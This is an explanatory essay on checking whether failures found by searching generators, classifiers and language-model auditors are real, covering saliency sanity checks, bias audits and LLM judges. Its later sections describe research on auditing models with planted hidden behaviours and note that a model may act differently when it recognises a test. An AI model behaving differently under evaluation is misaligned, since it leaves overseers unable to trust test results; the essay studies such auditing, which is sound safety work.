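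Generators can also agree because they share a text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. If the encoder doesn't preserve which colour belongs to which object, every generator that uses it may draw the wrong colours. The generator and the target can also share a text encoder. Fathi and colleagues compared OpenCLIP with a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 because the two have the same one. On photographs of two objects in their natural colours, OpenCLIP chose the other object's colour 87% of the time, and the diffusion classifier also did so most of the time. The two differed much more in how heavily they relied on backgrounds, so a shared component leads both models to make some of the same errors, but not all.

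In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) compared generators with different text encoders to help locate the cause of a failure. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an encoder from CLIP, while DeepFloyd uses the language model T5-XXL. DeepFloyd handled relations between words better, such as which adjective belongs to which noun, which suggests that the CLIP encoder caused many of those errors. Both generators had trouble with viewpoints and parts of objects. This comparison can't settle the cause because the generators differ in more than their encoders. Keeping the generator fixed gives cleaner evidence that text processing matters. When Kolors, one of Wei and colleagues' generators, was given a neutral English prompt, 46% of the faces it drew were female, compared with 0.3% for a gender-neutral Chinese prompt.

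### Searches of randomised networks

A stricter version of the second-classifier check replaces the target with a network that has learned nothing useful. The idea comes from work on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests.

- **Random weights.** The researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer from the top, and makes the map again. If it hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.
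- **Random labels.** The researcher shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so a map that looks the same for it can't explain how the original network connects pictures with labels.

Maps made from plain gradients changed when the weights changed, as they should. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same whatever happened to the weights, and resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. A person might find such a map convincing because it outlines the bird in the picture. In a later test with planted patch triggers, Casper and colleagues found that most of 16 such methods struggled to beat an edge detector at locating the trigger.

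The generator has a similar role in an attack, since it supplies recognisable objects whatever the target has learned. A researcher could run the "taxi" search on a network trained with shuffled labels and check whether people name awnings in the resulting images as often as they do for the real classifier. An advantage of this control over steering the GAN towards random latents is that the search still optimises pictures against a network. Nguyen and colleagues used a milder version, keeping their generator fixed and training the target network on altered photographs.

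Later work has shown that these tests are easy to misread. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* illustrates how much depends on the task. The 2021 study trained networks on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation then passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless method can pass too. Researchers often compare two maps, A and B, with a similarity measure that contains the factor

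(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is tiny. The method therefore appears very sensitive to the network, though its maps contain no information about it.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a good method may seem to fail. In a network g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones, randomising only g leaves φ intact, so anything φ discards still can't affect the output. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry even more of the original signal past the randomised part. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation, but better when the researchers blurred parts of the picture and measured the change in the classifier's score. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative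 Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

For attacks through generators, the researcher should therefore randomise the whole network or shuffle the labels, because randomising only the top could leave lower layers that still respond to stripes. Showing that the pictures differ between the real and the randomised network isn't enough, because an aimless search will produce different pictures every time. Counting how often people name the specific feature avoids that problem.

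Research on language models shows why the control is useful. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into features that people can, ideally, interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained language models and to copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. However, features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

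In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network being studied. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. A survey that measures only whether people can name something in a generated picture could be misleading in a similar way, because a GAN would score well even if the target were random.

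### Generator faults that belong to the classifier

Researchers who study a classifier by searching through a generator's images have to rule out errors by the generator. Researchers who audit generators have the reverse problem, because they often use a classifier to measure what the generator produced. The two searches can be almost identical. For example, both may prompt a generator for a cat and look for a picture that a classifier doesn't recognise as one. The classifier is at fault if people see a cat in the picture, and the generator is at fault if they don't.

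Liu and colleagues searched for failures of text-to-image models, but most of the pictures they first found were classifier errors. They combined several classifiers and added one trained only on the outlines of objects, so that changes in texture or style would mislead it less. In 40 runs, the share of reported failures that people attributed to the generator rose from 32.5% without the outline classifier to 77.5% with it.

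Their main comparison used 20 kinds of object and searched for latents that made the generator fail. Three people checked the results.

| Generator | Search | Success according to classifiers | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Plain gradient attack | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Liu and colleagues' method | 100% | 80.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Plain gradient attack | 59.8% | 11.3% |
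| DeepFloyd | Liu and colleagues' method | 100% | 74.6% |

With the plain attack on Stable Diffusion, people confirmed only about a fifth of the failures that the classifiers reported. Even the improved method would have overstated the generator's failures without the human check. In a search over written prompts, however, people found failures in more of Stable Diffusion's pictures than the classifiers did (67.5% versus 45.4%), probably because people judged the whole prompt while the classifiers looked only for the main object.

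Before using FairFace to estimate gender, race and age, Wei and colleagues tested it. It classified gender correctly for 97% of faces in a set of photographs and race for 90%. They then generated faces from prompts that specified these attributes and checked whether FairFace's labels matched the prompts. It classified gender almost perfectly for all six emotions, so its errors can't have produced the shift towards male faces.

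Their argument about race is weaker. FairFace recognised 70% of the faces that prompts had described as White and happy, and 80% of those described as White and disgusted. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier doesn't inflate the number of White faces for negative emotions. But a higher recognition rate for disgusted faces would raise the count. A rough calculation shows that this effect is small. If the rate for neutral faces were also 70% and FairFace mistook no other faces for White, the measured neutral share of 49% would mean a true share of 70%. If the true share were the same for disgust, the measured share would be 0.80 × 70%, or 56%. Wei and colleagues measured 81.4%, so the classifier could explain about 7 points of the 32-point increase.

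Attractiveness is harder to measure. On photographs, the researchers' attractiveness classifier was wrong for 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men. Of 257 women whom people had rated as average, the classifier put 56 in the high category and 35 in the low one, so it tended to rate women too high. In the audit, disgust raised the share of low ratings more for female faces than for male ones. The classifier's tendency would produce the opposite pattern, which helps the researchers' case. But a grimace may still affect the classifier's ratings of women and men differently. Asking people to rate a sample of the disgusted faces would test that.

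Checking a classifier against prompts assumes that the generator followed them. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) makes this assumption when it compares three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces, using the prompts as correct labels. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tests gender classifiers the same way, counting it as a classifier error when a prompt asks for a woman and the classifier answers "man". An audit of the generator could count the same picture as a generator error. Wei and colleagues had 19 people label 300 faces without seeing the prompts. Their labels matched the prompt for 89% to 97% of the White, Black and Asian faces, but they often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern ones. Wei and colleagues had already merged those three groups because FairFace was much less accurate for Indian and Latino faces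 in photographs. The survey suggests that prompts aren't reliable labels for these groups either.

### Language models that search for another model's failures

Researchers now use language models to look for unwanted behaviour in other language models, and the same questions arise. One model writes the scenarios and holds the conversations, taking the place of the image generator. The model under test replaces the classifier, and a third model, the judge, replaces the person who decides what the results show.

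Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool of this kind in *Bloom* and swap each of these parts. The judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour of interest. To test the tool against known answers, the researchers wrote instructions that gave Claude models ten unusual habits. They hid the instructions from the searching model and the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its unaltered counterpart. The scores clearly separated the two for nine habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. Without the unaltered model for comparison, the researchers would have attributed the self-promotion to their instructions.

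The results depended heavily on which model held the conversations. With the same scenarios and judge, most of the searching models found a gap of about 6 points between altered and unaltered models for a habit of growing more and more peppy, but GPT-5 found a gap of only 1 point. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit barely existed. The model that wrote the scenarios mattered too. When asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats than any other model.

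Gupta and colleagues also compared 11 judges' scores with human scores for 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined their instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which may have raised both correlations. With only 40 conversations, the 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.93, so the two models' ranking is uncertain.

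Tests with planted behaviours also have limits. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some search tools that worked well by themselves didn't help an automated investigator that could choose among them. Models that had learned a behaviour from artificial documents were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. A detection rate for one planting method may therefore not apply to another, let alone to behaviour that nobody planted.

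The unaltered model may not be a perfect control either. The LessWrong essay *your model organisms might be fried* reports that existing models with planted behaviours follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. A search could tell the two models apart by this general damage. A better control would be a model with the same amount of extra training on something harmless. *Bloom* avoids most of this problem because it alters its models with instructions, which don't change their weights.

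Generated scenarios can also contain traces like those in generated pictures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to another automated search tool, includes changes that make its scenarios more realistic, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In that case, a finding might hold only for conversations that look like tests, as the evenly striped awning works only in one generator's pictures.

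Studies of judges provide the clearest numbers on how much agreement counts as evidence. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges from three companies compare pairs of answers from nine systems. The 4,000 comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so each had a human vote. Two judges ranked the nine systems almost as people did, ordering only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently. Another, GPT-6 Luna, ordered 15 differently.

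Han and Kim then examined 23 pairs of systems in which people clearly preferred one system. The table shows how often the three cheaper judges, alone or together, reached a clear conclusion and agreed with people.

| Judge or judges | Clear conclusions | Conclusions that matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
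| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help, because both were wrong about the same pair. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Telling these two situations apart required the human votes.

Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't replace asking a different judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated answers add little when their errors are correlated. Larger judges weren't reliably better either. Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a robust improvement. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) separates a judge's random variation from its consistent tendencies. For three small judges, reversing the order of two translations changed 47% to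 63% of verdicts. Taking a majority of repeated answers in the same order wouldn't fix this.

Different judges can share errors too. In the comparisons where all three of Han and Kim's cheaper judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. But each vote came from a single person, who may sometimes have preferred the worse answer, so part of the excess may come from the voters rather than a bias the judges share.
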